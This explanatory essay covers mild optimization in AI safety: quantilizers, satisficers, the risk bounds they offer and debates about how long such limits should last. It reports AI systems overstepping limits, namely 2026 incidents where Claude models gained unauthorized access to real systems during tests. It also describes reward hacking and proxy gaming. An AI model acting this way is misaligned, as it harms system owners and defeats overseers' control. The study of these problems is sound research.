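# Mild optimization: temporary safety margin or lasting design principle?

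## Mild optimization and the question of how long it should last

Mild optimization means building AI systems that pursue a goal without pushing as hard as they can. Its advocates point out that designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so an AI system works from an approximation, and the harder it works, the more the flaws in that approximation matter. A system that stops at a good result should do less harm with a flawed goal than one that presses on to the best possible score. Researchers who accept this argument still disagree about how long the restraint should last, and some doubt that restraint deserves most of the effort.

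### The pink car

Suppose someone asks a powerful AI system to paint one car pink. The person wants one pink car, at an ordinary price, with the rest of the world left much the same. This is the *true objective*, meaning what the designers actually want, including the many conditions that nobody thinks to state and nobody could state completely. The system needs something it can compute, so the designers give it a *proxy*, a measurable or learned stand-in for the true objective. Here the proxy might be a score of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise.

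A second pink car earns nothing under that proxy, but the system can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. The paint may peel, the camera may be faulty, or the owner may respray the car tomorrow. A plan with a 0.9999 probability of producing at least one pink car has a higher expected score than a plan with a probability of 0.999, whatever else the better-scoring plan involves. Making a few spare pink cars would raise the probability slightly, as would making a few million or posting guards to keep people with spray guns away. As long as using more energy and material raises the probability at all, there is no natural stopping point. An agent that always takes the option scoring highest on its proxy is a *maximizer*, and a sufficiently capable maximizer would turn everything within reach into pink cars for a tiny increase in that probability.

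Capping the goal does not help, then, and neither does adding a second goal of being careful. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical system told to make only 1,000 paperclips, which spends every resource it has on making sure that there really are 1,000 and that its sensors work. It also describes a system penalized for side effects, which puts all its ingenuity into preventing bystanders from noticing it. In both cases, the system goes to excess in pursuing the part of the goal that its designers included to prevent excess.

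The general pattern is called *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". In AI safety, the law refers to the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the true objective once a system strongly optimizes it. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give a benign example: a basketball team that drafts players on height alone will end up with players somewhat worse than their height suggested, because height and ability are only loosely correlated. The dangerous variety, which they call extremal, occurs when selection pushes the system outside the range in which the proxy and the true objective were correlated. They point out that designers may see no sign of this problem under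 weak optimization. The proxy works until the system searches hard enough to reach options unlike any the designers had in mind.

*Optimization pressure* measures how narrowly a system selects among its options. Its unit is the bit, and each bit halves the set of options. A system that picks at random from the best fraction *q* of its options applies log₂(1/*q*) bits, so picking from the best 1 in 1,024 takes ten bits, picking from the best 1% takes about 6.6, and picking the single best option in a trillion takes about 40. A number of bits means little until someone specifies the reference set of options, because the best 1% of the ways human painters would paint a car is a very different set from the best 1% of everything a machine could physically do.

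Mild optimization, also called soft or limited optimization, means pursuing a goal with deliberately limited optimization pressure. The obvious method is to build a *satisficer*, an agent that accepts any option whose score passes a threshold, such as a 0.95 probability that one car is pink. Painting one car passes, but so does covering the galaxy in pink cars, with a probability of 0.99999999. The rule doesn't favour the smaller plan, so the agent carries out whichever plan it finds first. Taylor and colleagues give the example of an order for at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a threshold of 99.9%. The first plan a clever system considers might be to make as many paperclips as physics allows, and that plan may well pass.

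A *quantilizer* supplies the missing reference set. It starts from a *base distribution* of ordinary behaviour, such as the things human painters would do if asked for a pink car, weighted by how likely they would be to do each one. It ranks these options by the proxy and picks at random from the best fraction *q*. With *q* at 0.01, the result is probably a careful respray with good paint. Plans that no painter would contemplate score higher on the proxy, but they have almost no weight in the base distribution, so the quantilizer is very unlikely to pick them, which limits the expected harm. With *q* at 1 it imitates the painters, and as *q* shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximizer over whatever the base distribution contains.

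### Where the idea came from

The American economist and political scientist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisfice" in the 1950s to describe how people and other organisms choose. They have little time and information, so they look for an option that meets their needs and stop when they find one. Simon was describing creatures that could not maximize if they tried. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), proposed that designers could build an agent that satisfices even though it is able to maximize. According to Taylor and colleagues, Bostrom acknowledged that an extreme plan might still pass the agent's threshold. Stuart Armstrong had already raised a different objection in "Satisficers want to become maximisers" (October 2011), one of the oldest posts in the *Mild Optimization* index on the forum LessWrong.

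Jessica Taylor's quantilizer was an attempt to keep the idea and fix the rule. Taylor was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the theory of advanced AI safety. She posted the central result in September 2015 and wrote it up for a workshop at the 2016 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Her opening example was a maximizer told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, adds the example of a system told to cut cancer rates, which might find that it can do so by raising the rate of some other fatal illness. A quantilizer is less likely to adopt that plan, however well it scores, provided that its base distribution gives such a bizarre plan a low probability. MIRI described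 the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. The score directs it towards good outcomes, sometimes by routes a human would not have taken, and the base distribution keeps it near familiar routes.

Much depends on that proviso. Taylor and colleagues, writing a few months after the workshop, thought that choosing the base distribution was the main problem with quantilizers. A random sample from it has to be safe, and a sample from its best 1% has to be likely to do the job. This is easy for painting a car, because there are many competent painters. For a disease nobody knows how to cure, the best 1% of what people would try may contain nothing that works, and the designers then have to choose between a safe system that fails and a riskier one with a smaller *q*.

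The phrase "mild optimization" entered MIRI's research programme with the 2016 agenda already quoted, which Taylor wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch. Many other names were proposed at the time, including "good-not-great optimization" and "optimehzation". The seventh of the agenda's eight problems was to design systems that pursue a goal "without trying too hard" and settle for a good result, where a maximizer would spend more resources looking for the best one. The agenda divided the field into value specification, which tries to make the proxy match the true objective more closely, and error tolerance, which assumes the proxy will be wrong somewhere and tries to keep the consequences small. Mild optimization is a fairly pure form of error tolerance, because limiting how hard a system optimizes can reduce the harm from an error even if nobody knows where the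 error is.

Mild optimization is easy to confuse with impact measures, another item on the same list, which penalize a system for changing the world more than its task requires. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the agenda, distinguishes the two by what the designers limit. Impact measures limit how much change the system chooses to cause, while mild optimization limits how much effort it puts into choosing. A system can try as hard as possible to have a low impact, and its search can then exploit a small mistake in the definition of impact, just as it could exploit one in the original goal. A mild system with the same impact measure would search less hard and so be less likely to exploit the mistake. The two therefore work well together, and MIRI hoped that a system combining several of the eight features would deserve much more confidence than a system with only one.

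Engineers had used mild optimization for years before it had a name, and Taylor and colleagues cite two examples. Developers routinely stop training a model early, because a model that fits its training data too closely does worse on new data. Makers of computer games limit how many moves ahead a chess opponent can search, because it is difficult to specify an opponent that challenges the player but not too much. Taylor and colleagues add that many AI systems of the time were mild only because they were weak, and that designers could rely on this less as systems improved. Making systems mild deliberately was harder than it looked, because penalizing a system for optimizing too hard requires measuring optimization, which they did not know how to do in general.

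They also required that a solution to any item on the list work for systems far more capable than any in existence. They considered a safeguard inadequate in the long term if it depended on a system failing to think of a particular strategy. They did not say whether designers who had a working limit should ever remove it.

### Three answers

Jeremy Gillen treats limited optimization as a stopgap. In his January 2023 post "Soft optimization makes the value target bigger", he proposed using limited systems as research assistants that could run an experiment or solve a mathematical problem without a full account of human values. Their main job would be to help people find a more permanent solution to the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want). Stronger systems could follow once that problem was solved.

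Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician who leads a group at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), holds that the limit should be permanent. In *My lab’s small AI safety agenda*, last updated in April 2024, he concludes that people must try to "prevent that any powerful AI agent optimizes for any objective whatsoever". He considers this necessary but not sufficient for safety. PIK's *The SatisfIA project* describes the designs his group is developing, in which the user specifies the goal as an *aspiration*, a target value or range to hit, with no credit for exceeding it.

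John Wentworth would focus on the objective. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, he writes that he and some other researchers expect little substantive progress on alignment until someone answers basic questions about agency, such as what it means for a piece of the world to optimize. His own question is how abstraction works. He is looking for definitions that hold up however hard a system optimizes them.

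These positions are not opposed in practice. Gillen wrote his post in a training programme for alignment researchers, with Wentworth as his mentor, and a laboratory can limit its systems while it works on better objectives. The positions differ on what the limit is for, and therefore on how much safety has to depend on it.

### What would settle the matter

Limiting how hard a system optimizes leaves a safety margin before its proxy fails. Gillen needs that margin to last for one period of research, while people monitor the system. Heitzig needs whatever protection a non-maximizing design gives to last indefinitely, through a very large number of decisions and each new generation of systems. People can also use up the margin deliberately. Demski and Garrabrant describe the quantilizer's setting as a knob that seems to improve performance with every turn, while the risk rises until a failure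 that may come suddenly. Someone who expects developers to leave that setting alone for a few years may reasonably doubt that they will do so permanently.

A limited system may not stay limited. An agent that accepts any adequate way of getting the car painted may build a second agent that maximizes, if that is an easy way to get it painted. An agent has *reflective stability* if, given the chance to change itself or build a successor, it prefers to keep its own way of making decisions. Gillen and Heitzig both need either reflective stability or some outside means of enforcing the limit. If Wentworth's programme succeeded, the problem would be less pressing, because a maximizer is much less worrying when its objective is right.

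Heitzig disagrees with Gillen and Wentworth about whether any proxy can become good enough to lift the limit on optimization. He thinks nobody will ever formalize human welfare well enough. If he is right, Gillen's stopgap has no end date and becomes permanent by default, without the designs a permanent measure would need. Wentworth's position depends on a good enough proxy being possible and on the necessary theory arriving before very capable systems do. Gillen's stopgap is partly a response to the possibility that the theory will arrive too late.

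The last dispute is about how much benefit would be lost if a limit on optimization were never lifted. MIRI said that agents that look for good strategies, but not the best ones, reduce "both the benefits and the risks" of systems more intelligent than people. Giving up some benefits for a few years may be worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe, but a permanent limit would keep sacrificing benefits for as long as a safe maximizer could have done better, and it would give an advantage to any developer who ignored it. Heitzig disputes that the loss is so large. He says that maximizing an imperfect proxy tends to produce poor results by the standard of what people actually value, so an agent that does not maximize need not be weak. He argues that much of the apparent loss is therefore only a loss in the proxy.

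## How limiting optimization creates a safety margin, and how the margin is used up

The quantilizer is the easiest mild system to analyse, because its designers can limit the harm it does without knowing what the harm would be. Taylor's short proof shows where the safety margin comes from and how a system can use it up.

### How a quantilizer chooses

Suppose that painters who are asked to paint a car pink use one of four methods. Half of them brush on household paint, 30% spray the car in the driveway, and 15% respray it in a body shop. The remaining 5% respray it in a body shop, seal it with a hard lacquer and pour the leftover solvent down the drain. These percentages are the base distribution. The proxy is the probability that the car ends up pink, which is lowest for household paint and rises with each method to its highest value for the lacquer job. The owner would object to pouring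 solvent down the drain, but the proxy doesn't account for it.

A quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 takes actions from the top of the ranking until they make up a tenth of the base distribution. The lacquer jobs supply 5 percentage points and the plain body-shop jobs the other 5. It then picks at random within that tenth, so it chooses each of these two methods half the time and never chooses to paint with a brush. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the general rule that every action above the cut-off gets its base probability divided by *q*, the action at the cut-off gets whatever probability is left over, and actions below it get none.

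The share of painting jobs that pollute the drain rises from one in twenty when people do them to one in two when the quantilizer does. This is the largest increase possible with *q* at 0.1, since no outcome can become more than ten times as likely.

### Why the bound needs no knowledge of the harm

Write D(a) for the probability of an action under the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. The rule above guarantees that Q(a) ≤ D(a)/*q* for every action. Now let c(a) be the cost of the action, on any scale, provided that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

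expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost under the base distribution.

This derivation doesn't depend on what the cost measures, so the inequality holds at once for polluted drains, deaths, and harms nobody has thought of. The designers only need reason to believe that ordinary behaviour does little harm on average.

The factor of 1/*q* is a worst case, which occurs when all the harmful actions are in the top fraction. If the painters who pollute the drain also did the worst paint jobs, the quantilizer would never copy them.

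Taylor also proved that no other method gets a higher expected proxy score for the same protection. If an agent gave even one action a probability above the ceiling of D(a)/*q*, all the hidden cost might lie in that action, and the guarantee would fail. Under the ceiling, the agent gets the highest expected score by giving the top-scoring action as much probability as allowed, then the next, until the probabilities sum to 1, which is what a quantilizer does. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* argues that this theorem matters more than the general advice to stay close to a safe policy. The theorem applies when designers can specify a safe way of behaving but know nothing about the cost except that it is never negative.

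Looser mixtures of imitation and maximization lack this protection. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) gives the example of an agent that maximizes the proxy minus a penalty for unusual behaviour. Such an agent usually settles on one action and takes it every time, however rarely people take it. If one painter in a million would take that action, the agent makes it a million times more likely. Where the options are continuous, as with the exact angle of a spray gun, any single option has a base probability of zero and the possible loss has no limit. The quantilizer's protection therefore depends on choosing at random as well as staying close to ordinary behaviour.

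### How repeated use spends the margin

Suppose that each human action in some job has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a quantilizer with *q* = 1/100 takes over the job. Each of its actions then has at most a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a catastrophe. Over a million actions, the total risk is at most 10%. Over ten million, the bound reaches 100% and no longer provides any assurance.

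The designers can reduce the risk by raising *q*, which makes the system milder. To hold the total risk to 1% over a million actions, they need a risk of at most one in a hundred million per action, so they have to raise *q* from 0.01 to 0.1. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

| Actions taken | Highest total risk with *q* fixed at 0.01 | Smallest *q* that keeps total risk within 1% |
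|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 10% | 0.1 |
| 10 million | no guarantee | 1 (plain imitation) |
| 100 million | no guarantee | none is large enough |

Every doubling of the number of actions requires doubling *q*, which removes one bit of optimization pressure. Between the first row and the third, the system loses all 6.6 bits it started with. After that it can only imitate people, and because imitation has the human rate of catastrophe, even a perfect imitator has a total risk of up to 10% at 100 million actions. A system that takes a thousand actions a second takes ten million in less than three hours.

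The guarantee gives only an upper bound, and the real risk may be much lower. If catastrophic actions score no better on the proxy than other actions, a quantilizer picks them about as often as people do, whatever the value of *q*. Designers cannot count on this, though, because an error that inflates an action's score makes it more likely to land in the top fraction. They also need evidence for the one-in-a-billion figure. To establish it by observation with 95% confidence, they would need to watch about three billion human actions without seeing a catastrophe.

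### Limiting each step or the whole plan

The table assumes that each catastrophe comes from a single action, but many harms require a combination of actions. Suppose a fire in the body shop requires someone to leave the ventilation off and a heater on. Among human painters, each lapse happens in 1% of jobs, independently of the other, so a fire happens in one job in 10,000. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately, with *q* at 1/100, can raise each lapse from 1% to certainty if the lapses score well. A fire is then also certain, 10,000 times as likely as before, although neither step exceeded its own limit of a 100-fold increase. If the system instead draws the whole job from the best 1% of whole jobs, the chance of a fire cannot exceed 1%.

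The factors multiply with each step. Ten steps at 1/100 allow an increase by a factor of 100 to the tenth power. To hold a ten-step plan to a total factor of 100, the designers would have to set *q* at about 0.63 for each step, discarding only the worst 37% of options each time. With a hundred steps, each choice could discard less than 5% of options.

A commenter on the LessWrong question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* argues that a hundred actions, each at the 99th percentile of what people do, don't add up to a plan at the 99th percentile, and that the result soon looks like nothing a person would do. The commenter is not sure this is entirely bad, since many moderate steps might bring some other kind of benefit that nobody yet understands, but the quantilizer's guarantee no longer applies.

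Limiting the whole plan has a drawback, which is that the system does much less useful selection. Suppose the system draws all million actions from the table as one plan, chosen from the best 1% of such plans. People carrying out a million actions would have about a one-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe, and multiplying by 100 gives 10%, the same bound as before. But the whole-plan quantilizer chooses from the best 1% only once, while the step-by-step quantilizer does so a million times. Limiting each step therefore gets far more work done for the same risk when harms come from single actions, but it offers almost no protection when they come from combinations of actions. Designers have to know which kind of harm they face, which the original bound did not require.

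### Other ways the margin runs out

Higher stakes use up the margin even if *q* and the number of actions stay the same. The factor of 1/*q* multiplies the average harm from ordinary behaviour, which is greater in an operating theatre than in a body shop. If the average hidden harm per action is a thousand times greater in the new job, one action there uses as much of the margin as a thousand did in the old one.

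The base distribution can also stop describing ordinary behaviour. One person selling some shares is ordinary and almost always harmless. A system that makes the same sale from a million accounts in the same minute might cause the market crash in Taylor's original example, even though each sale looks normal. The human record only covers the effects of sales made without a million others at the same time.

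Designers cannot write down a base distribution, so they would probably have to learn one from data. The LessWrong post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests training a model on human text, prompting it to describe how a good person would accomplish the task, drawing many samples and keeping the best. As with a quantilizer, this limits how much more likely any answer can become, because *n* draws make it at most *n* times as likely as a single draw would. The method also takes a lot of computation, since 100 draws give only 6.6 bits of optimization and a million give about 20. Asking for an extremely capable person gets better answers, but it moves the model towards people who rarely exist and whose mistakes matter more. With enough draws, the model might even imitate a deceptive AI that pretends to be a capable human. The post concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the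 underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

The prompt alone can use up most of the margin. Carey points out that language models such as GPT-3, which generate human-like text, can count as quantilizers with a very low *q*, equal to the probability that a person would write the prompt. If one human document in a million begins with a given prompt, a harmful kind of answer could be a million times as common after that prompt as in human writing generally. Carey concludes that any quantilizer guarantee for such models is very weak.

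Some harms are already common in the base distribution. With *q* at 0.05, the quantilizer in the pink-car example always chooses the lacquer job and pollutes the drain. A harm that people cause at a rate of *q* or higher can fill the entire top fraction, and the bound gives no protection against it. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* expects training data that was unsafe from the start to be a bigger problem than the trade-off between filtering and safety.

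### When the bound is worth having

In 2019, Carey asked when a designer should prefer a quantilizer to the simpler alternatives of imitating people or maximizing the proxy. He split the true objective into the proxy and a hidden part that the designers left out, and assumed that the hidden part causes an average loss of at most *k* under human behaviour. His reasoning was that designers may forget to mention some possible failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

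Quantilizers suit settings where the hidden part can be very bad but never very good. If it is never positive, the quantilizer's guaranteed result is its expected proxy score minus *k*/*q*. Suppose *k* is 1 and the average proxy score is 10 for human behaviour, 40 for the best tenth and 60 for the best hundredth. Imitation then guarantees 9, quantilizing at 0.1 guarantees 30, and quantilizing at 0.01 guarantees −40. A moderate limit gives the best guarantee here because some fairly common actions score much higher than average. If the proxy gave every action a similar score, imitation would give the best guarantee, since departing from human behaviour would add risk for little gain. Full maximization almost never gives the best guarantee when *k* is above zero, because *k*/*q* grows without limit as *q* shrinks and proxy scores rarely grow as fast.

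The guarantee can fail when some actions have hidden benefits. Suppose that 1% of what people do has a hidden benefit of 1,000, another 1% has a hidden loss of 1,000, and everything else has no hidden effect. The average hidden effect is zero, so *k* is zero and human behaviour looks perfectly safe. But a quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 may pick only from the harmful 1% and lose 1,000 every time. This is why the cost in Taylor's proof must never be negative. When hidden effects have no limit in either direction, Carey proves that only exact imitation has any guarantee, because any departure might lose benefits that offset harms. When hidden losses have a known limit, he finds that the best guarantee comes from either imitating or maximizing, rather than from a quantilizer in between.

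Carey thinks that a fully general, autonomous system faces hidden effects without limit in both directions, because its actions could have consequences across the whole future. For such a system only imitation is safe, and imitation can produce something that thinks faster than people but not better. Quantilization remains a candidate for narrower tasks under four conditions listed in *When to use quantilization*:

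- It is enough to do better than a human demonstrator by some small factor.
- The demonstrator has put everything important into either the proxy or the demonstrations.
- The system does not make rare and enormous benefits any rarer.
- The proxy rises steeply enough to make leaving human behaviour worthwhile.

He thought the question of whether any important task meets these conditions was still open and needed experiments.

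Carey's own experiments used three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading proxies. In one, a car had to get out of a valley as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right, so the maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill. In another, a hopping robot had to travel forwards, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forwards, so the maximizer leaned until it fell over. The third was a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey counted this as cheating, and the maximizer did it. He trained his quantilizers to copy the best-scoring human attempts, with cutoffs ranging from the top half to the top 1%, and they did better than the maximizers on every task.

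Imitating all the human attempts was a harder baseline to beat. In the hopping task, the quantilizer that copied the top 1% did much better than plain imitation, but those with a larger *q* barely improved on it. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory also failed to predict where they would succeed. The quantilizer had a guarantee only in pinball, where the hidden part was never positive, but the best result came from the hopping task. Carey notes that the theorems did not strictly apply, because his quantilizers saw only samples of human behaviour and could only approximate the exact rule. The results are good evidence against maximizing a bad proxy, but only weak evidence that quantilizing human behaviour improves on imitating it.

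### Choosing among many good states

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) relies on an assumption about how rare errors are, rather than on trust in human behaviour. Its agent moves among a set of states and receives a reward between 0 and 1 in each, but in some corrupt states the reward it observes is wrong. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. The paper shows that an agent that maximizes observed reward can do almost as badly as possible, and so can one that allows for corruption and tries to maximize the true reward. Both may settle on a single state whose high reward is false.

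Their quantilizing agent visits every state, lists those whose observed reward passes a threshold, picks one at random and stays there. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.97. They assume that good states are plentiful, with at least half of all states having a true reward of 0.5 or more and at least 3% having 0.97 or more, so at most about 3% of the listed states can be corrupt. The agent therefore has about a 97% chance of a true reward of at least 0.97, and its average reward is at most 0.06 below the best possible. The guarantee weakens quickly as corrupt states become more common. By the same calculation, the shortfall could reach 0.19 if 1% of states are corrupt and 0.53 if 10% are.

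Random choice helps here because corrupt states are often the ones a maximizer looks for. How the agent randomizes also matters. Everitt and colleagues describe a case in which one action leads to a good state and all the others lead to a corrupt one. A maximizer with some randomness added by common methods spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state, because so many actions lead there. A quantilizer that chooses between the two states, rather than among actions, ends up in the good one half the time. Similarly, choosing at random among high-scoring plans may achieve nothing, because they may all lead to the same false reward.

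The risk in this result does not grow with time because the agent is assumed to make its important choice only once, to be able to stay in any state it likes, to face no state that is a trap, and to receive a reward of zero at worst. A real system that had to visit every state to learn its reward might be destroyed in the process, and people around it might be killed. Everitt and colleagues also define a quantilizer for settings where the agent cannot stay put, but they call it unsuitable for practical use because it needs too much data, memory and computation. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page calls the quantilizer "more of a theoretical tool" than a design anyone could build, and an undated comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, describes training one as an open problem.

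### A finite budget

If *q* is fixed, a system can take only a fixed number of actions before the total risk exceeds what people will accept. That number is the acceptable total risk multiplied by *q* and divided by the base risk per action. With the figures above, including a *q* of 0.01 and an acceptable total risk of 1%, it is 100,000 actions.

This kind of budget suits Gillen's stopgap, because a research assistant that proposes a few thousand experiments might stay well within it for the whole period. Even if no one changes *q*, the budget can run out if the research takes longer than planned or the assistant is so useful that its owners run a thousand copies.

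If the limit is permanent, the number of actions is unlimited. To keep the total risk constant, the designers would have to raise *q* every time use doubled until the system merely imitated people, and the risk would keep growing even then. They would have to add something that lowers the base risk, such as human approval before any irreversible step. The bound also gives no special protection against options such as building a successor that maximizes, which it treats as one more rare cost. Heitzig's aspiration-based designs don't rest on Taylor's bound, so this arithmetic does not refute them, but they would also have to keep a small risk per decision from adding up over an unlimited number of decisions.

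Improving the objective, which Wentworth favours, makes the budget larger. If the designers add the drain to the proxy, the polluting lacquer job falls down the ranking and its harm is no longer hidden. If they can show that the average hidden harm of ordinary behaviour has fallen tenfold, the system can take ten times as many actions, or use 3.3 more bits of optimization pressure, for the same total risk. This is hard to show, because most of the harm may come from options so rare that the designers have never seen anyone choose them.

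## Mild optimization as a way to buy time

Gillen wants a limited system to help solve alignment "in a more permanent and robust way" before anyone builds anything stronger, so the limit has to last only as long as that work takes.

### A research assistant that avoids the unfamiliar

People would show Gillen's assistant examples of each task done well and done badly, perhaps a set of laboratory experiments, and score each outcome. From the scores, the assistant would learn to estimate how good an outcome is likely to be and how far to trust that estimate. It would then avoid outcomes of uncertain value, including any very unlike the examples. If one way of running an experiment would cut off a hospital's electricity, the assistant would choose another way because it had seen nothing like that outcome, although nobody had labeled it as bad.

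Gillen considers this achievable because uncertainty is easier to learn than values. Human values are complicated, so a system that has seen a thousand scored experiments may still misjudge an unfamiliar situation. The rule of trusting the estimate less as situations get further from the examples is simple and works for new situations as well as old ones. He also proposed a formula that sets the limit according to how reliable the estimate is.

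The plan works only if the limited system is strong enough to contribute something that matters before the safety margin runs out. People also need a way to test whether they can safely loosen the limit. Without one, they would have to keep the limit indefinitely or remove it on a guess.

### One task at a time

Yudkowsky's version concerns the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He contrasts two designs. A "Sovereign" pursues long-term goals on its own judgement, so its designers would have to get human values right at the start. A task-directed AGI carries out limited orders from people, each of which it can finish with bounded effort.

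The Arbital page *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* gives several reasons why the second design might be safer. The system can ask its users what they meant, before and during the work. It doesn't need to be as powerful as possible. And describing a safe way to do one valuable task may be simpler than describing everything people value. Specifying how to cure cancer without killing the patients is hard, but much easier than specifying what would make the whole future good.

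That fuller account can then wait. Yudkowsky's candidate for it is *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought more clearly and were more like the people they wish to be. His colleagues at MIRI doubted that anyone could get an AI to pursue such a goal within the few months or years that the first developers of AGI might have. They wanted to use a limited system to end the period of acute danger, in which any careless developer could cause a catastrophe. People would then have a stable period to improve their judgement and solve the full alignment problem before settling on any long-run goals.

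An action large enough to end the danger is a *pivotal act*. Yudkowsky's usual example is building self-replicating microscopic machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip that developers use to train AI. He uses it to indicate how much power the task would take, not as a proposal, and says the act he has in mind would be easier to align.

Mild optimization is one of several restraints that such a system would need. Another is to leave out dangerous abilities, so that a system might know a great deal about materials and almost nothing about human minds. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky suggests not running a dangerous search, which is safer than running it and counting on a harmless answer. He warns that leaving abilities out is harder than it looks, because a system can often work out a missing ability from its general ones, and because becoming more capable helps with almost any task. Owners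 of a system that obeys orders also face the temptation to misuse it for as long as they have it. Yudkowsky thought that moving from a Sovereign to a task-directed system might only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

A narrow task does not make a system mild. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in the summer of 2026 in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open. Anthropic's preliminary explanation includes both the misleading set-up and "recklessness", meaning that the model was willing to do real harm to solve the exercise. The company has not established how well the models understood that the systems were real. The task was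 narrow, but nothing limited the effort the models put into it.

### Drifting off the rails

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a problem for any plan that restrains each system separately while discussing an impact measure proposed by Alex Turner. Christiano doubted that the typical disaster would be one system doing something drastic. He expected AI to make the world change faster and become more complicated, until people had to rely on AI to get anything done and had little idea where it was taking them. The world would then probably "just drift off the rails over the course of a few months or years".

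Suppose a company uses one mild system to set its prices, another to write its contracts and a third to review the work of the first two. Every price and contract resembles something a competent employee might have produced, so each passes inspection. Ten years later, nobody at the company can explain its commitments or run it without the systems. The quantilizer's guarantee offers little protection here, because the damage comes from handing all of this work to the systems, while a single contract that an employee could have written does almost no harm.

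Christiano also questioned what "low impact" would mean for the work he wanted AI to do, which included negotiating agreements, improving institutions and managing the effects of new technology. A system that helps people through a period of rapid change needs to have large effects. He thought low impact made most sense in a world that had already agreed not to transform itself with AI and worried about doing so by accident, and he considered that world unlikely.

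Turner replied that limits on individual systems could still slow the drift. If each system can change the world only slightly, and the impact measure prevents many systems together from exceeding the sum of their allowances, the world changes more gradually and people have longer to react. He accepted that using such systems to answer important research questions would not seem to be low-impact.

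Gillen thinks that most objections to impact measures do not apply to soft optimization, but that one does. Limiting optimization prevents a system from exploiting errors in its goal, but it does not help society decide where to go. He proposes keeping the period of limited optimization short, so that the more powerful system that follows can help people avoid drifting.

That conclusion holds only if the more powerful system's objective is good enough for people to depend on it safely. Drift comes from speed and dependence, and a more powerful system would increase both. If the alignment solution were slightly wrong, people would drift faster and be less able to notice. Christiano's worry is therefore a good reason not to rely on limited systems for decades, but someone who wants a permanent limit could use the same worry to argue for slowing everything down.

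### Would a safe system be strong enough?

Gillen and Yudkowsky both want to postpone the hardest part of alignment. But Gillen would have the limited system do alignment research, which Yudkowsky considers one of the most dangerous jobs to give it.

Yudkowsky set out his reasons in a written discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He expected that, in the best case, there would be between three months and two years in which only a few developers had AGI and could all hold back from making it dangerously powerful. Somebody would have to use that time to prevent everyone else from causing a catastrophe. He argued that if people could do this without a very powerful system, they could do it now, so he concluded that a system weak enough to be harmless would be too weak to do this.

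Ngo suggested that the decisive act could be to use an AI to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky answered that such a system would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, both of which seemed to him more dangerous than advanced engineering. A team that could control such a system would do better to first use a less dangerous one for some other decisive act.

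Ngo's main reply was that solving intellectual problems differs from pursuing outcomes in the world. A system trained mostly to make predictions might understand far more than people do and still lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals. He pointed to GPT-3, which could do some reasoning without being much of an agent. Yudkowsky thought that training a system in one ability also gives it related ones. A system trained to drive red cars can also drive blue cars, and he thought the skills for proving difficult theorems overlap with those for manipulating people. He was open to a system that did nothing but prove theorems, but he did not know how theorems could avert the catastrophe. One reader of the discussion suggested hiding most facts about the physical world and human biology from the system, and using only solutions that people could check.

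Later events give each of them some support. Developers have since trained their models to act as agents, working through long tasks with software tools, and the 2026 incidents are the kind of thing Yudkowsky feared. These incidents do not show that capable systems have to be agents, because developers chose to train them that way. On the other side, AI has begun to do useful alignment research well before it could take over the world, though this research is much more modest than the kind Yudkowsky was discussing.

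### Automated alignment research in 2026

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, agreeing with whatever the user believes, and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each kind, four agents wrote a survey of existing methods. Five more, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the small model on one chip, received a score and posted it on a shared leaderboard for the others to build on.

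The score combined three to five public safety tests, and a method scored zero if it failed to improve on any one of them. A method also had to pass a check that the model had not become clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Other agents inspected the code for cheating.

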